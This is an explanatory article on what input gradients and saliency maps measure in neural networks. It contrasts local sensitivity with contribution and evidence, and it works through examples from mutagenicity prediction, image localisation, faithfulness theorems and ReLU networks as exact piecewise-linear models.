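# What an input gradient measures: local sensitivity or evidence for a prediction

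## Input gradients and the questions they are asked to answer

An input gradient is a list of derivatives, one for each number that goes into a machine-learning model. Each derivative is the rate at which one chosen output of the model changes when that number alone changes slightly. Researchers use input gradients to study which parts of an input had to do with a single prediction of a neural network, such as the pixels of a photograph, the measurements in a patient's record or the words of a film review. For images, they usually display the gradient as a heatmap that is bright where the derivatives are large, and many readers take the bright pixels to be the reason for the prediction. People disagree about whether this reading is right, and much of the disagreement arises because they use the same heatmap to answer different questions.

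### From an input to its gradient

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as cat, dog and lorry. Its input is a list of numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, called features. A feature is the red, green or blue value of one pixel in a colour photograph, or one measurement in a table. A language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) by a vector of numbers called an embedding, and each number in that vector is a feature.

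From the features the classifier computes one number for each class, the class score or logit. Class scores can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. A last step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities. With k classes and scores S₁ to Sₖ, the probability of class i is

Pᵢ = exp(Sᵢ) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂) + … + exp(Sₖ)).

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Every score appears in the denominator, so the probability of a class can change even when its own score doesn't. If the second score falls from 1 to −1, the first class goes from 0.67 to 0.84 with its score still at 2. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred the class score to the probability when they searched for images that a network would rate as typical of a class. They also used the class score for their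 heatmaps, as has most later work. Below, "the gradient" means the gradient of a class score unless the text names another output.

The input gradient of a score S at an input x is the vector of partial derivatives gᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ, evaluated at x. Its basic use is to predict the effect of small changes. If each feature xᵢ changes by a small amount δᵢ, the score changes by approximately g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … , but this approximation may fail badly for large changes. In a linear model, the derivatives are the coefficients, which are the same for every input. In a neural network, they generally differ between inputs, so each gradient describes one output at one input.

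Finding these derivatives by nudging one feature at a time and rerunning the model would be slow, because a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features and would need as many extra runs. Backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks, computes them all at once. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) shows how, using a function small enough to follow by hand, y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂), at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5.

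The forward pass evaluates the operations in order and stores the results: ln 2 is 0.693, the product is 10, sin 5 is −0.959, and y is 11.652. The backward pass starts at the output with the value 1, the derivative of y with respect to itself, and works towards the inputs. It multiplies by each operation's derivative along the way, and where a variable feeds several operations, it adds their contributions. For x₁, the logarithm contributes 1/2 and the product contributes x₂, or 5, so the derivative of y is 5.5. For x₂, the product contributes x₁, or 2, and the sine term contributes −cos 5, about −0.284, so the derivative is 1.716. Raising x₁ from 2 to 2.01 adds about 0.055 to y, as the derivative of 5.5 implies.

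A single backward pass computes both derivatives, and it would do the same for 150,528 of them. According to the survey, the gradient of a single output takes less than six times as much computation as one evaluation of the function, and typically two to three times as much, however many inputs there are. It also takes more memory, because the computer has to keep the intermediate values. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains that the forward pass, which produces those values, fixes the point at which the backward pass evaluates the derivatives. In training, backpropagation differentiates the model's error with respect to its weights. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) points out that the same software computes an input gradient by differentiating a chosen output with respect to the input variables.

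### From a gradient to a saliency map

A colour image yields three derivatives per pixel, but a heatmap shows only one value per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues use the largest absolute value of the three, so a pixel with derivatives of 0.2 for red, −0.7 for green and 0.1 for blue gets the value 0.7. These values form the saliency map. For their published maps, they averaged the results over ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) describes a common alternative that squares the derivatives.

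Either way, the map loses the sign of the derivative, so a pixel that would raise the score if it were brighter looks the same as one that would lower it by the same amount. The map also doesn't show how bright each pixel is now. A pixel's brightness affects the map only as part of the image at which the derivatives are taken, so a completely black pixel can be the brightest spot on a saliency map.

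### Sensitivity, contribution and evidence

Someone looking at such a map may want to know about sensitivity, meaning how fast the score changes when a feature moves slightly from its present value. *Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants* (2026), which applies neural networks to a problem in topology, phrases the question as "Which feature change causes the steepest immediate change in the output?" The gradient answers this by definition. Weather forecasters knew the quantity before it reached neural networks. They call it adjoint sensitivity and use it to find the features of the starting state on which a forecast depends most steeply, as Higgs, Jones and colleagues explain in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026).

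A reader may instead want to divide the score among the features. Each feature's share is its contribution, which is measured against a reference input called a baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that a baseline is needed because people blame a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. For object recognition, they use a black image to represent the absence of everything. A contribution is negative when the feature lowers the score.

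Most people who ask for an explanation seem to want a third thing, evidence, meaning the things present in this input that the decision rests on. Montavon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network that detects cars. Sensitivity concerns what would make the image more or less of a car, while the more basic question is what makes it a car. They call a feature relevant if it is present in the data and the model reacts to it.

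Evidence and contribution are closely related, and many authors use one word for both, but there is a reason to distinguish them. Suppose a classifier recognises a black cat on a pale sofa, and the baseline is a black image, so the cat's pixels have the same values as the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists a condition called "missingness", under which a feature equal to its baseline value receives a contribution of zero. The sofa therefore receives the whole score and the cat none. This is correct as a measure of contribution relative to black, but it is an odd answer to the question of what in the picture made the network predict "cat".

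### Two investments

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, separate sensitivity from contribution with an example that needs no network. A linear model forecasts a person's capital in ten years, C, from two investments:

C = 1.05 x₁ + 10 x₂.

The gradient is (1.05, 10). It ranks the second investment first whatever the amounts invested, because a dollar added to x₂ always brings in almost ten times as much as a dollar added to x₁. This is the right ranking for someone deciding where to put the next dollar.

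If x₁ is $100,000 and x₂ is $1,000, the forecast is $115,000. With a baseline of nothing invested, the first investment contributes 1.05 × 100,000 = $105,000 and the second 10 × 1,000 = $10,000. (The paper prints the second figure as $1,000, evidently a slip, since the two must add up to $115,000.) Most of the forecast capital therefore comes from the first investment, even though it has the smaller gradient. Changing the amounts or the baseline changes the contributions but not the gradient.

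| Amounts (x₁, x₂) | Baseline | Gradient | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000, $1,000 | $0, $0 | 1.05, 10 | $105,000, $10,000 |
| $1,000, $100,000 | $0, $0 | 1.05, 10 | $1,050, $1,000,000 |
| $100,000, $1,000 | $95,000, $0 | 1.05, 10 | $5,250, $10,000 |

The last row describes an investor who already had $95,000 in the first investment and wants to know what effect the new money will have. The model, input and forecast are the same as in the top row, but the second investment now ranks above the first.

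In this example, the contributions in the top row can serve as the evidence for the forecast. Removing the first investment lowers the forecast by $105,000, and removing the second lowers it by $10,000. Because the model is linear, neither figure depends on whether the other investment is still there. In a neural network, the effect of one feature usually depends on the others, and different ways of measuring contribution start to give different results.

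Sensitivity and contribution can also differ in a highly nonlinear model. Higgs and colleagues trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations whose solutions trace a butterfly shape and switch chaotically between its two lobes. Near the middle, where the variables x and y are both close to zero, a tiny change in either can send the trajectory into the other lobe, so the gradient is large. The contributions of x and y there are small when zero is the baseline, because both are close to it. Over 500 sampled states, the correlation between the gradients and the contributions computed with such a built-in baseline lay between −0.08 and 0.02, and rose to at most 0.35 when the comparison ignored signs. Poor training does not explain the gap, since the network forecast the system almost perfectly and the same difference appeared when the researchers calculated reference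 values for sensitivity and contribution directly from the equations.

### Terms for the arguments that follow

The choice of baseline is partly a convention. Sarpong and Commey list the zero vector, the average input, a sample from the training data and a structured reference such as a blurred copy of the image. The zero vector is less neutral than it looks, because what it represents depends on how the data were prepared. If each feature's mean has been subtracted from the training images, the zero vector represents the average image rather than a black one.

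Completeness means that the contributions of all features add up to the difference between the function's output at the input and its output at the baseline, but it does not determine the individual contributions. Sarpong and Commey apply integrated gradients to the function f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). This method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies each feature's average by the change in that feature. From the baseline (0, 0), each feature receives 1/2. From (1, 0), the first feature receives 0 and the second receives 1. Both results satisfy completeness for the same prediction.

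Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) used it to improve saliency maps and described it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. Its baseline is therefore zero, even if the user did not choose one. For the two investments, it gives the exact contributions. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), it gives 1 for each feature, a total of 2, but the function rises only from 0 at the baseline to 1. The method therefore does not satisfy completeness in general.

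A removal test replaces chosen features with neutral values, such as zeros, and measures how the output or the accuracy changes. To test a heatmap, an experimenter removes the highest-ranked pixels and checks whether the score falls quickly. The test is popular because people can use it without agreeing on what an explanation is, but its results need careful interpretation. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that the altered images can look unnatural, so the score may drop only because the training data contained nothing like them. The result also depends on how much is removed at once. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of an image with grey squares, the heatmap centred on the main subject only if the squares were large.

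### Four views

Researchers hold four views on what a gradient reveals. The first is that it explains the decision. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) defined an explanation as the gradient of a class probability, and Simonyan and colleagues applied gradient maps to large image networks. The second view concerns networks built from ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) treats such a network as a set of linear models, each exact in its own region of inputs, with the gradient giving the coefficients of the model that applies to a particular input. Third, Ancona and colleagues and Montavon and colleagues hold that the gradient measures sensitivity, and that finding contributions requires a different calculation.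 Fourth, *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) argues that the gradient of a class score need not describe the classifier, because class scores with very different gradients can produce the same probabilities.

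## The view that the gradient explains a decision

Baehrens and colleagues set out to explain single predictions because decision trees were then the only classifiers that came with such explanations. Feature selection could identify the measurements a classifier needed across a whole dataset, but these can differ from the ones that matter for one input. In one of their examples, the positive class fills a right-angled triangle in the plane. Both coordinates are equally important over the whole dataset, but near either of the two shorter sides the class depends almost entirely on one of them. An explanation of one decision therefore has to reflect where that input lies, as a gradient does.

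### The definition

Suppose that a classifier assigns the input x₀ to class c. Baehrens and colleagues define the explanation of that decision as the gradient, at x₀, of the probability that the input belongs to some other class:

ζ(x₀) = ∂P(Y ≠ c | X = x)/∂x, evaluated at x = x₀.

An entry with a large absolute value marks a feature that influences the decision. A positive entry means increasing the feature would make class c less likely. Problems with two classes allow a simpler version, the gradient of the probability of the positive class, in which a positive entry means increasing the feature would make that class more likely. For any input assigned to the positive class, the two versions have opposite signs, so a reader has to know which one a plot uses.

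The definition depends on how Baehrens and colleagues interpret the question of why an input received its label. They treat it as the question of how the input would have to change to receive a different label. On this reading, sensitivity is the explanation itself rather than a stand-in for it.

Their experiment with iris flowers illustrates this. A classifier uses four measurements of each flower to separate *Iris versicolor* from two other species, *Iris setosa* and *Iris virginica*. It labels both of the others "not versicolor", but for different reasons. The petals of *setosa* are too small for *versicolor* and those of *virginica* are too large, so the gradients for the two species point in opposite directions. A ranking of the four measurements for the whole dataset would not show this difference.

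### Mutagenic compounds

The most substantial test came from drug discovery. A drug must not be mutagenic, which means it must not cause mutations in DNA. Baehrens and colleagues had laboratory results for 6,512 compounds and described each compound by how often it contained each of 142 molecular substructures. They trained a Gaussian process classifier, which predicts a smoothly varying probability from a compound's similarity to the training examples, on 2,000 of the compounds. For the other 4,512, they computed the gradient of the predicted probability of being mutagenic. The classifier had an area under the ROC curve of 0.84, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

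Toxicologists already knew that ten of the substructures were toxic and that five were detoxifying, meaning they counteract certain toxic ones. Nobody gave the model this information, but nine of the ten toxic substructures had predominantly positive gradients. When the researchers ranked all 142 features by average gradient, these nine had a mean rank of 19. The five detoxifying ones had a mean rank of 138, close to the lowest possible mean rank for five features, 140. Baehrens and colleagues conclude that a chemist who didn't know which substructures were toxic or detoxifying could have discovered this from the gradients.

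The exception was the substructure aromatic nitrosamine, which ranked 81st. Very few compounds in the data contained it, so the model probably never learned that it was toxic. If so, the small gradient describes the model correctly. The comparison with toxicology tests the model and the gradient together. Good agreement is evidence that both are right, but a disagreement could come from an error in either.

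The steroids are a harder test because they are an exception to a general rule. Epoxides, which are rings of one oxygen and two carbon atoms, tend to make molecules mutagenic. The gradient for epoxide was positive in almost all the non-steroids that contained one, but just below zero in almost all the steroids that did. Toxicologists had reported in 1983 that epoxides do not have their usual effect in steroids, and the model learned this from the test results alone. An average over all compounds would have hidden the exception. The gradients also suggested that a second toxic substructure, aliphatic nitrosamine, has a weaker effect in steroids, which was a new observation as far as the researchers knew.

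A medicinal chemist has good reason to want the gradient, because the work usually starts from a lead compound, a molecule with a promising effect, and consists of deciding what to add or remove. Knowing how much an existing piece contributes to the predicted risk is of limited use if the chemist can't remove it. The gradient ranks the possible modifications of this molecule by how steeply each would raise or lower the predicted risk. But it describes the effect of adding a tiny fraction of a group such as an epoxide. Using it to infer the effect of adding the whole group depends on the model being smooth enough that the slope stays about the same over the full step.

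### Editing a 2 into an 8

Baehrens and colleagues also explained a classifier of handwritten digits, trained on 47 images of a 2 and 53 of an 8, each 16 by 16 pixels. The classifier was a support vector machine, which outputs a label but no probability, so they built a second model to imitate it and computed that model's gradient. The second model, a Parzen window estimate, calculates the probability of a class from the labels of nearby training images, giving closer ones more weight. It disagreed with the original classifier on 2% of the test images.

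For several of the 2s, the gradient is large at blank pixels where an 8 would have strokes. To test whether the gradient showed how to edit the digit, the researchers changed the image in equal steps along it. Some of the 2s turned into 8s as the missing lines appeared. One training image labelled as a 2 was a dash, included by mistake, but its gradient still indicated which strokes to add and which to remove.

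On this reading, the digit is a 2 and not an 8 because those strokes are missing. People often explain things by pointing to an absence, which some other methods cannot express. Gradient times input, for example, assigns zero to blank pixels if their value is zero. However, the explanation depends on the alternative class. A classifier that separates 2s from 7s would presumably need different strokes to change its answer for the same 2.

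The edits worked less well in the other direction. Many of the 8s never became 2s, and Baehrens and colleagues suspected that some of them lay deep inside the cluster of 8s, far from any boundary.

### Inputs far from a boundary

They acknowledged this limit with an example of three clusters of points in a horizontal row. The middle cluster belongs to one class and the two outer clusters to the other, so only the horizontal coordinate matters. The probability of the middle cluster's class peaks at the centre of that cluster. Every derivative is zero at the peak, so the explanation for the most typical member of the class is a list of zeros.

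Their remedy uses the Hessian H, the table of all second derivatives. When the first derivatives are zero, a small move δ changes the probability by about ½ δᵀHδ. For a given length of move, the probability of leaving the class rises most along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue, which in this example is the horizontal direction. The Hessian therefore identifies the right feature, but not whether to increase or decrease it, because a move either way leads out of the class.

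The remedy fails where the probability is completely flat, because the second derivatives are zero there too. Critics use flat functions as a counterexample to gradient explanations in general. For flat regions, Baehrens and colleagues suggest widening the windows of the imitating model so that it slopes gently towards the boundary. In their illustration, the width that best matched a support vector machine gave zero vectors in the interior of each class. A larger width gave more useful vectors, which pointed to the other class, but it matched the support vector machine less closely. A still larger width gave some vectors that pointed the wrong way.

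The central problem also affects attribution methods that don't use derivatives. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) considers people who want a different decision, such as a better credit score. It calls an attribution method recourse sensitive if, whenever a person could make a change that improves the outcome enough, the attribution points towards such a change. It proves that for some continuous models, no attribution method can be recourse sensitive and also vary continuously with the input.

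To see why, suppose the middle cluster has borders at −1 and 1 and each person can move by up to 1.2. A person at −0.5 can get out only on the left and a person at 0.5 only on the right, so the attribution must be negative at −0.5 and positive at 0.5. If it varies continuously, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it indicates no direction even though everyone there can get out on at least one side. Otherwise, it must jump from one direction to the other.

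### From compounds to photographs

Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to deep image networks, citing Baehrens and colleagues as predecessors. They wanted to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on a class score, and they gave two justifications for using the size of the derivative.

This view starts from a linear model, whose score for an image I is wᵀI + b. Simonyan and colleagues treat it as obvious that the size of each weight in w defines the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but its first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates it for small changes to the image, is a linear function with the derivatives as its weights. (In a ReLU network, this linear function is exact over a whole region, and another of the four views starts from this fact.) If weights rank the pixels by importance in a linear model, derivatives should do the same in the network,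 at least near the given image.

The weak step in the argument is the premise about linear models. In the forecast with two investments, the investment with the smaller weight contributed more. Pixels are easier to compare than sums of money of very different sizes because they all share one scale from dark to bright, but a black pixel with a large weight still adds nothing to a linear score if black has the value zero. Whether that pixel is important depends on what "important" means, and the Taylor expansion doesn't define it. The expansion only justifies interpreting the network's gradient in the same way as the linear model's weights.

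The other justification is that a pixel with a large derivative has to change only a little to change the score a lot. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1. If the derivative is 0.5, raising the score by 0.1 takes a change of about 0.2 in that pixel. If the derivative is 0.05, it would take a change of 2, which is twice the whole range from black to white. This reasoning holds for small changes and matches how Baehrens and colleagues read the gradient. Simonyan and colleagues add that such pixels can be expected to lie where the object is, but they give no argument for this. A network could well be more sensitive to changes in the background, for instance if a new object there would point to a different class.

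The same step is still common. In a single sentence, the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a pixel with a large gradient both as one where a small change would most change the prediction and as one the network is "looking at".

### Finding the object

Simonyan and colleagues supported their expectation with an experiment. They trained a network on 1.2 million photographs with class labels but no information about where the objects were, and used its saliency maps to locate objects. They took the brightest 5% of pixels in each map as a sample of the object's colours and the dimmest 30% as a sample of the background's. A colour segmentation algorithm then divided the whole image into object and background, and they drew a box around the largest connected piece of the object. They needed the segmentation because a saliency map may cover only the most distinctive part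 of an object, such as an animal's face.

In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, which allowed five guesses per image, the method had an error of 46.4%. The winning entry, which was trained on object positions, had an error of 29.9%. Simonyan and colleagues had entered a method supervised in that way the year before, on the same data, and its error was 50.0%. The 2013 result was remarkable for maps that needed only one backward pass and came from a network trained without object positions.

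It is weaker evidence that the maps explain decisions. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a method can find many objects without using a network. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) reports an error of 46.3% for a fixed central box covering half the image, and 41.7% for gradient maps from the GoogLeNet network. (These figures come from a test that supplies the correct class, so the 46.3% is not comparable with the 46.4% in the challenge.) The gradient maps do contain information about the object's position, but they beat the fixed box by less than five percentage points.

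The procedure for turning a map into boxes can matter more than that. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) reports an error of 37.1% in the ImageNet test for another type of heatmap, the class activation map. It used a mixture of tight and loose boxes for the top three classes. In Dabkowski and Gal's comparison, which used one box per image and a somewhat different setting, class activation maps had an error of 48.1% and did worse than the box in the centre.

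A perfect localisation score doesn't show that the network relied on the object. Dabkowski and Gal describe a dataset in which polar bears are the only class photographed in snow, so a classifier could label every bear correctly by detecting snow. An accurate map of what it uses would highlight the snow and fail the localisation test, while an inaccurate map that outlined the bear would pass. *Believe The HiPe* (2021) describes a milder case, in which a network recognises a fridge partly by the microwave nearby. For this reason, *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) suggests that maps that point outside the object may be the most informative. Both papers still use localisation as a rough check, because if a method regularly finds the objects, the classifier probably relies on them considerably. Otherwise the match would be a strange coincidence. This reasoning depends on results from many images,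 however, so it can't establish that the map for any one image is accurate.

Localisation can also improve in measurements without a consistent improvement in tests of reliance. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained networks to classify brain tumours in MRI scans, with and without an extra objective that keeps the heatmap consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. They used Grad-CAM, a method based on gradients at an inner layer instead of the pixels. The extra objective raised the proportion of heatmaps whose brightest point lay inside the tumour from 27% to 36%. Of three tests that removed or restored parts of the image in order of their brightness in the heatmap, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The dataset is also a real counterpart of the polar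 bears, because earlier work had shown that a model can predict the type of tumour from parts of the scan outside it.

### A formal defence

*Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) defends the gradient without appealing to how heatmaps look. An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model really does, and researchers often measure this by how well a simple substitute model reproduces the original model's predictions near an input. The paper objects that a substitute can be accurate for the wrong reasons. Suppose a lender's model gives low scores to everyone in an ethnic group whose members mostly have low incomes. A substitute that uses only income may reproduce those scores well, but its explanation would hide the discrimination.

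They therefore define faithfulness by the effect of each feature. An attribution method is locally qualitatively faithful if, for every input, there is some distance ε within which changing any one feature alone moves the probability of the class in the direction its score indicates. Raising a feature with a positive score must raise the probability, and lowering it must lower the probability. The reverse must hold for a feature with a negative score. They prove that the gradient satisfies this definition for every differentiable classifier. They also prove that any other faithful method can give positive scores only to features whose derivative is positive or zero, and negative scores only to features whose derivative is negative or zero.

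For the size of the scores, they require that

C(x + h) = C(x) + hᵀs + e(h),

where C is the probability of the class, h is a change of the input, s is the vector of scores and the error e(h) shrinks faster than h does. Only the gradient meets this condition.

Most of that last conclusion follows from how the condition on size is defined. The condition is the textbook definition of a derivative, with the scores in place of the gradient. Potyka and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient satisfies it by definition, and the proof that nothing else does is the standard proof that a function has only one gradient at a point.

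The condition on signs is less circular, but it too concerns small changes of one feature from its present value, which is what a derivative measures. The agreement it implies is also weaker than the paper's phrase "qualitatively equivalent" suggests, because the theorem rules out only opposite signs. The definition does not restrict scores of zero, so a method that gives every feature a score of zero at every input is faithful. A faithful method may also give a positive score where the gradient is zero. For example, if a probability rises with x³, raising x from 0 always raises the probability, although the derivative at 0 is zero. Potyka and colleagues consider a stricter definition, under which a zero score means that small changes of the feature have no effect, but they show that no method can satisfy it for every classifier. Their counterexample has a probability that rises in both directions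 from a minimum, much like the probability of leaving the middle cluster.

The definition also excludes contributions. Take a linear score of 2x at x = −3, with a baseline of zero. The gradient is 2, because raising x raises the score. The contribution is −6, because the score at x = −3 is 6 lower than at the baseline. Both numbers are correct, but only the gradient has the sign that the definition requires.

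Potyka and colleagues made the same choice in their experiments. They trained logistic regression models on three datasets, about banknotes, breast tumours and diabetes, and compared each method's ranking of the features with the ranking by the model's weights. The gradient's rank correlation was 1 on all three. SHAP, which divides the output among the features by averaging each one's effect over different combinations of the others, had correlations between −0.07 and 0.27. For a linear score with independent features, SHAP gives each feature its weight times its distance from the average, so its ranking should differ from that of the weights. Potyka and colleagues nevertheless take the low correlations as a failure of SHAP, though they grant that whether scores should represent the local slope is a philosophical question.

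Their theorems apply to features that vary continuously. They attribute the noisy gradients that others had found for images and text to the data being discrete, as with whole-number pixel values and the presence or absence of words. The mutagenicity study is the most convincing experiment for this view, but its substructure counts are also whole numbers, so the theorems do not cover it.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) is more informative because it fixes a task before comparing methods, namely telling whether a model's output responds to small changes in a feature. If the changes are small enough, the gradient always gives the right answer. SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than guessing in the worst case, if the class of possible models is rich enough. Both methods satisfy completeness, so they depend on the model's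 output at a baseline that may be far from the input. Two models that behave identically around an input can therefore receive different attributions because they differ elsewhere. It is also possible for two models to receive the same attribution even though they behave in opposite ways around the input.

This supports the chemist's use of the gradient, but only for small steps. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested larger steps on trained networks, changing one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They used each method to infer whether an increase or a decrease would raise the output more, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. On simple tabular data, gradients and other local methods could outperform SHAP and integrated gradients. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method they tried performed close to random guessing.

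## The view that the gradient is the exact local model of a ReLU network

Simonyan and colleagues used the gradient as the weights of a linear approximation to a network's output. In a ReLU network, that linear function plus a constant equals the output exactly throughout a region around almost every input. On this view, one can explain how the network reached a prediction by writing down the linear model that produced it.

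### A network with two units

A ReLU unit adds a constant, called a bias, to a weighted sum of its inputs. If the result is positive, the unit is active and outputs that result. Otherwise, it is inactive and outputs zero. As long as no unit switches between these states, each layer only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds fixed numbers, so the layers together compute a linear function of the network's input plus a constant.

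A network with two features and two hidden units is small enough to work through:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂)

f = 2h₁ − h₂ + 0.5.

At the input (3, 1), the two sums are 3 and 1. Both units are active, so the formula holds without the ReLUs:

f = 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − (x₁ − 2x₂) + 0.5 = x₁ + 4x₂ − 1.5.

The output is 3 + 4 − 1.5 = 5.5. The gradient is (1, 4), the two weights of this function, and the local constant is −1.5. Repeating the calculation for the other combinations of active units gives four linear regions.

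| Active units | Region | Output | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ | x₁ + x₂ > 1, x₁ > 2x₂ | x₁ + 4x₂ − 1.5 | (1, 4) |
| h₁ only | x₁ + x₂ > 1, x₁ < 2x₂ | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1.5 | (2, 2) |
| h₂ only | x₁ + x₂ < 1, x₁ > 2x₂ | −x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.5 | (−1, 2) |
| neither | x₁ + x₂ < 1, x₁ < 2x₂ | 0.5 | (0, 0) |

The output is continuous across the edges of the regions, but the gradient jumps. Suppose x₂ stays at 1 while x₁ falls from 3. The output first falls at a rate of 1. Once x₁ drops below 2, the second unit is inactive and the rate is 2. Below 0, the first unit is inactive as well, and the output stays at 0.5. The linear model from (3, 1) gives an output of 2.5 at (0, 1), but the network's output there is 0.5.

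Exactly on an edge, the gradient may not exist, and software then uses the value from one side. Inputs rarely land there.

### The formula for deeper networks

Sudjianto and colleagues give a formula for any number of layers. For each hidden layer, they write the states of the units as a diagonal matrix D, with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. The layer then turns its input v into D(Wv + b), where W contains its weights and b its biases. With two hidden layers, the network is

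f(x) = W₂D₂(W₁D₁(W₀x + b₀) + b₁) + b₂.

Multiplying out gives f(x) = wx + c, with

w = W₂D₂W₁D₁W₀

c = W₂D₂W₁D₁b₀ + W₂D₂b₁ + b₂.

Inside a region the matrices D₁ and D₂ do not change, so the derivative of f with respect to x is exactly w. Backpropagation does the same multiplication from left to right, setting the entries of inactive units to zero at each hidden layer. In a network with several outputs, each output has its own weight vector. In *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020) point out that these vectors together form the region's Jacobian, the table of all first derivatives.

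Every edge of a region is flat, because within the region each unit's sum is also a linear function of the input. The regions are therefore convex, so if two inputs lie in the same region, every input on the straight line between them does too. The result also holds for convolutional, recurrent and graph networks, for which Villani and McBurney (2023) derive the corresponding formulas in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*.

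### Reading a network as a set of linear models

Sudjianto and colleagues value the resulting set of linear models because it is exact. Computing the gradient requires no approximation or sampling, whereas methods that explain a prediction by fitting a simple substitute model only approximate the network, and their explanations can vary with the inputs they sample.

Their main application was a bank's model of mortgage defaults. Banks have to show that the variables in a credit model have sensible effects, which is easy with a regression but hard with a neural network. They trained a small network, with two hidden layers of five units, on 55 predictors and found 62 regions. The local weights matched lenders' expectations, with a better credit score lowering the predicted risk and a larger loan relative to the value of the house raising it.

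Larger networks soon have too many linear models to read. Sattelberg and colleagues call listing all of a network's regions "wildly impractical", since their number can grow exponentially with depth. Sudjianto and colleagues therefore list only the regions that contain training data, but there can still be many. When they trained a network with four hidden layers of 40 units on four fifths of a set of 9,871 credit records, the training records fell into 7,423 regions, almost one linear model per record. Of these regions, 98.2% contained either a single record or several with the same outcome.

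When a region contains few records, its weights still describe the network exactly there, but they are weak evidence about what makes a borrower risky. Sudjianto and colleagues call these local models questionable and limit their interpretation to regions with enough data.

A region's model may also be useless outside that region. In another of their examples, a network separated points in two concentric rings. The linear model from the largest region had an area under the ROC curve of 0.74 on the training points in that region, but only 0.50, no better than guessing, on all the training points. On the credit data, by contrast, several of the local models with the most records did better on the whole dataset than in their own region, because the models' weights were similar.

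To obtain fewer models, the researchers merged nearby regions with similar weights and fitted a new regression to each merged group. For the credit records, this left between one and two groups on average over 100 repetitions. The merged models had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.805 on test data, compared with 0.800 for the original networks. An ordinary logistic regression was therefore enough for a dataset on which the network had used thousands of linear functions. For the mortgages, three regressions replaced the 62 regions and predicted slightly better than the network. These regressions are easy to read, but they are new models fitted to the data. Their weights are not the gradients of the original network, so the simplification loses the exactness that made the approach attractive.

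### The distance to the nearest edge

Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, worked out how far an input can move before its linear model may stop applying. Let z be the sum that a unit computes before the ReLU. Within the region z is linear in the input, so the distance to the edge where this unit switches is

|z| / ‖∇z‖,

where ‖∇z‖ is the length of the gradient of z with respect to the input. The smallest of these values over all hidden units is the distance to the nearest edge. At (3, 1) in the two-unit network, the first unit gives 3/√2, about 2.12, and the second gives 1/√5, about 0.45. The linear model is therefore exact for changes of length up to 0.45 in any direction, and for longer changes in some directions.

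Distances in trained networks can be much smaller. Lee and colleagues trained a four-layer network on MNIST, a standard set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. It classified 98% of the test digits correctly. Each of the 10,000 test digits lay in a different region, and the median distance to the edge of that region was 0.0006.

They also measured changes to one pixel at a time. For the median digit, changing at least one of the pixels by only 0.0053 was enough to reach the edge of the linear region. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one of the 256 grey levels is about 0.004, so making a single pixel two levels brighter or darker could replace the linear model with another.

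Training can enlarge the regions. Lee and colleagues added a penalty for edges close to the training data, which raised the median distance to 0.0092 without reducing accuracy. In a network that was less accurate by one percentage point, the median distance reached 0.030. Some digits in that network, including some 1s and 7s, shared a region and therefore had identical gradients.

A short distance to an edge is less of a problem if the next region has almost the same weights. Crossing an edge usually switches only one of a large network's many units. Someone reading a heatmap needs to know how much the gradient changes between images that look alike. Lee and colleagues tested this with photographs from 256 categories. They allowed each pixel to change by at most 8/256 of the full range and searched for the change that most altered the gradient of the correct class score. In their examples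 from a normally trained network, the shapes in the gradient map were unstable, yet only 42 of the 1,024 altered photographs received a new label. Two similar pictures with the same predicted class can therefore have quite different gradients, even though each gradient is exact for its own picture.

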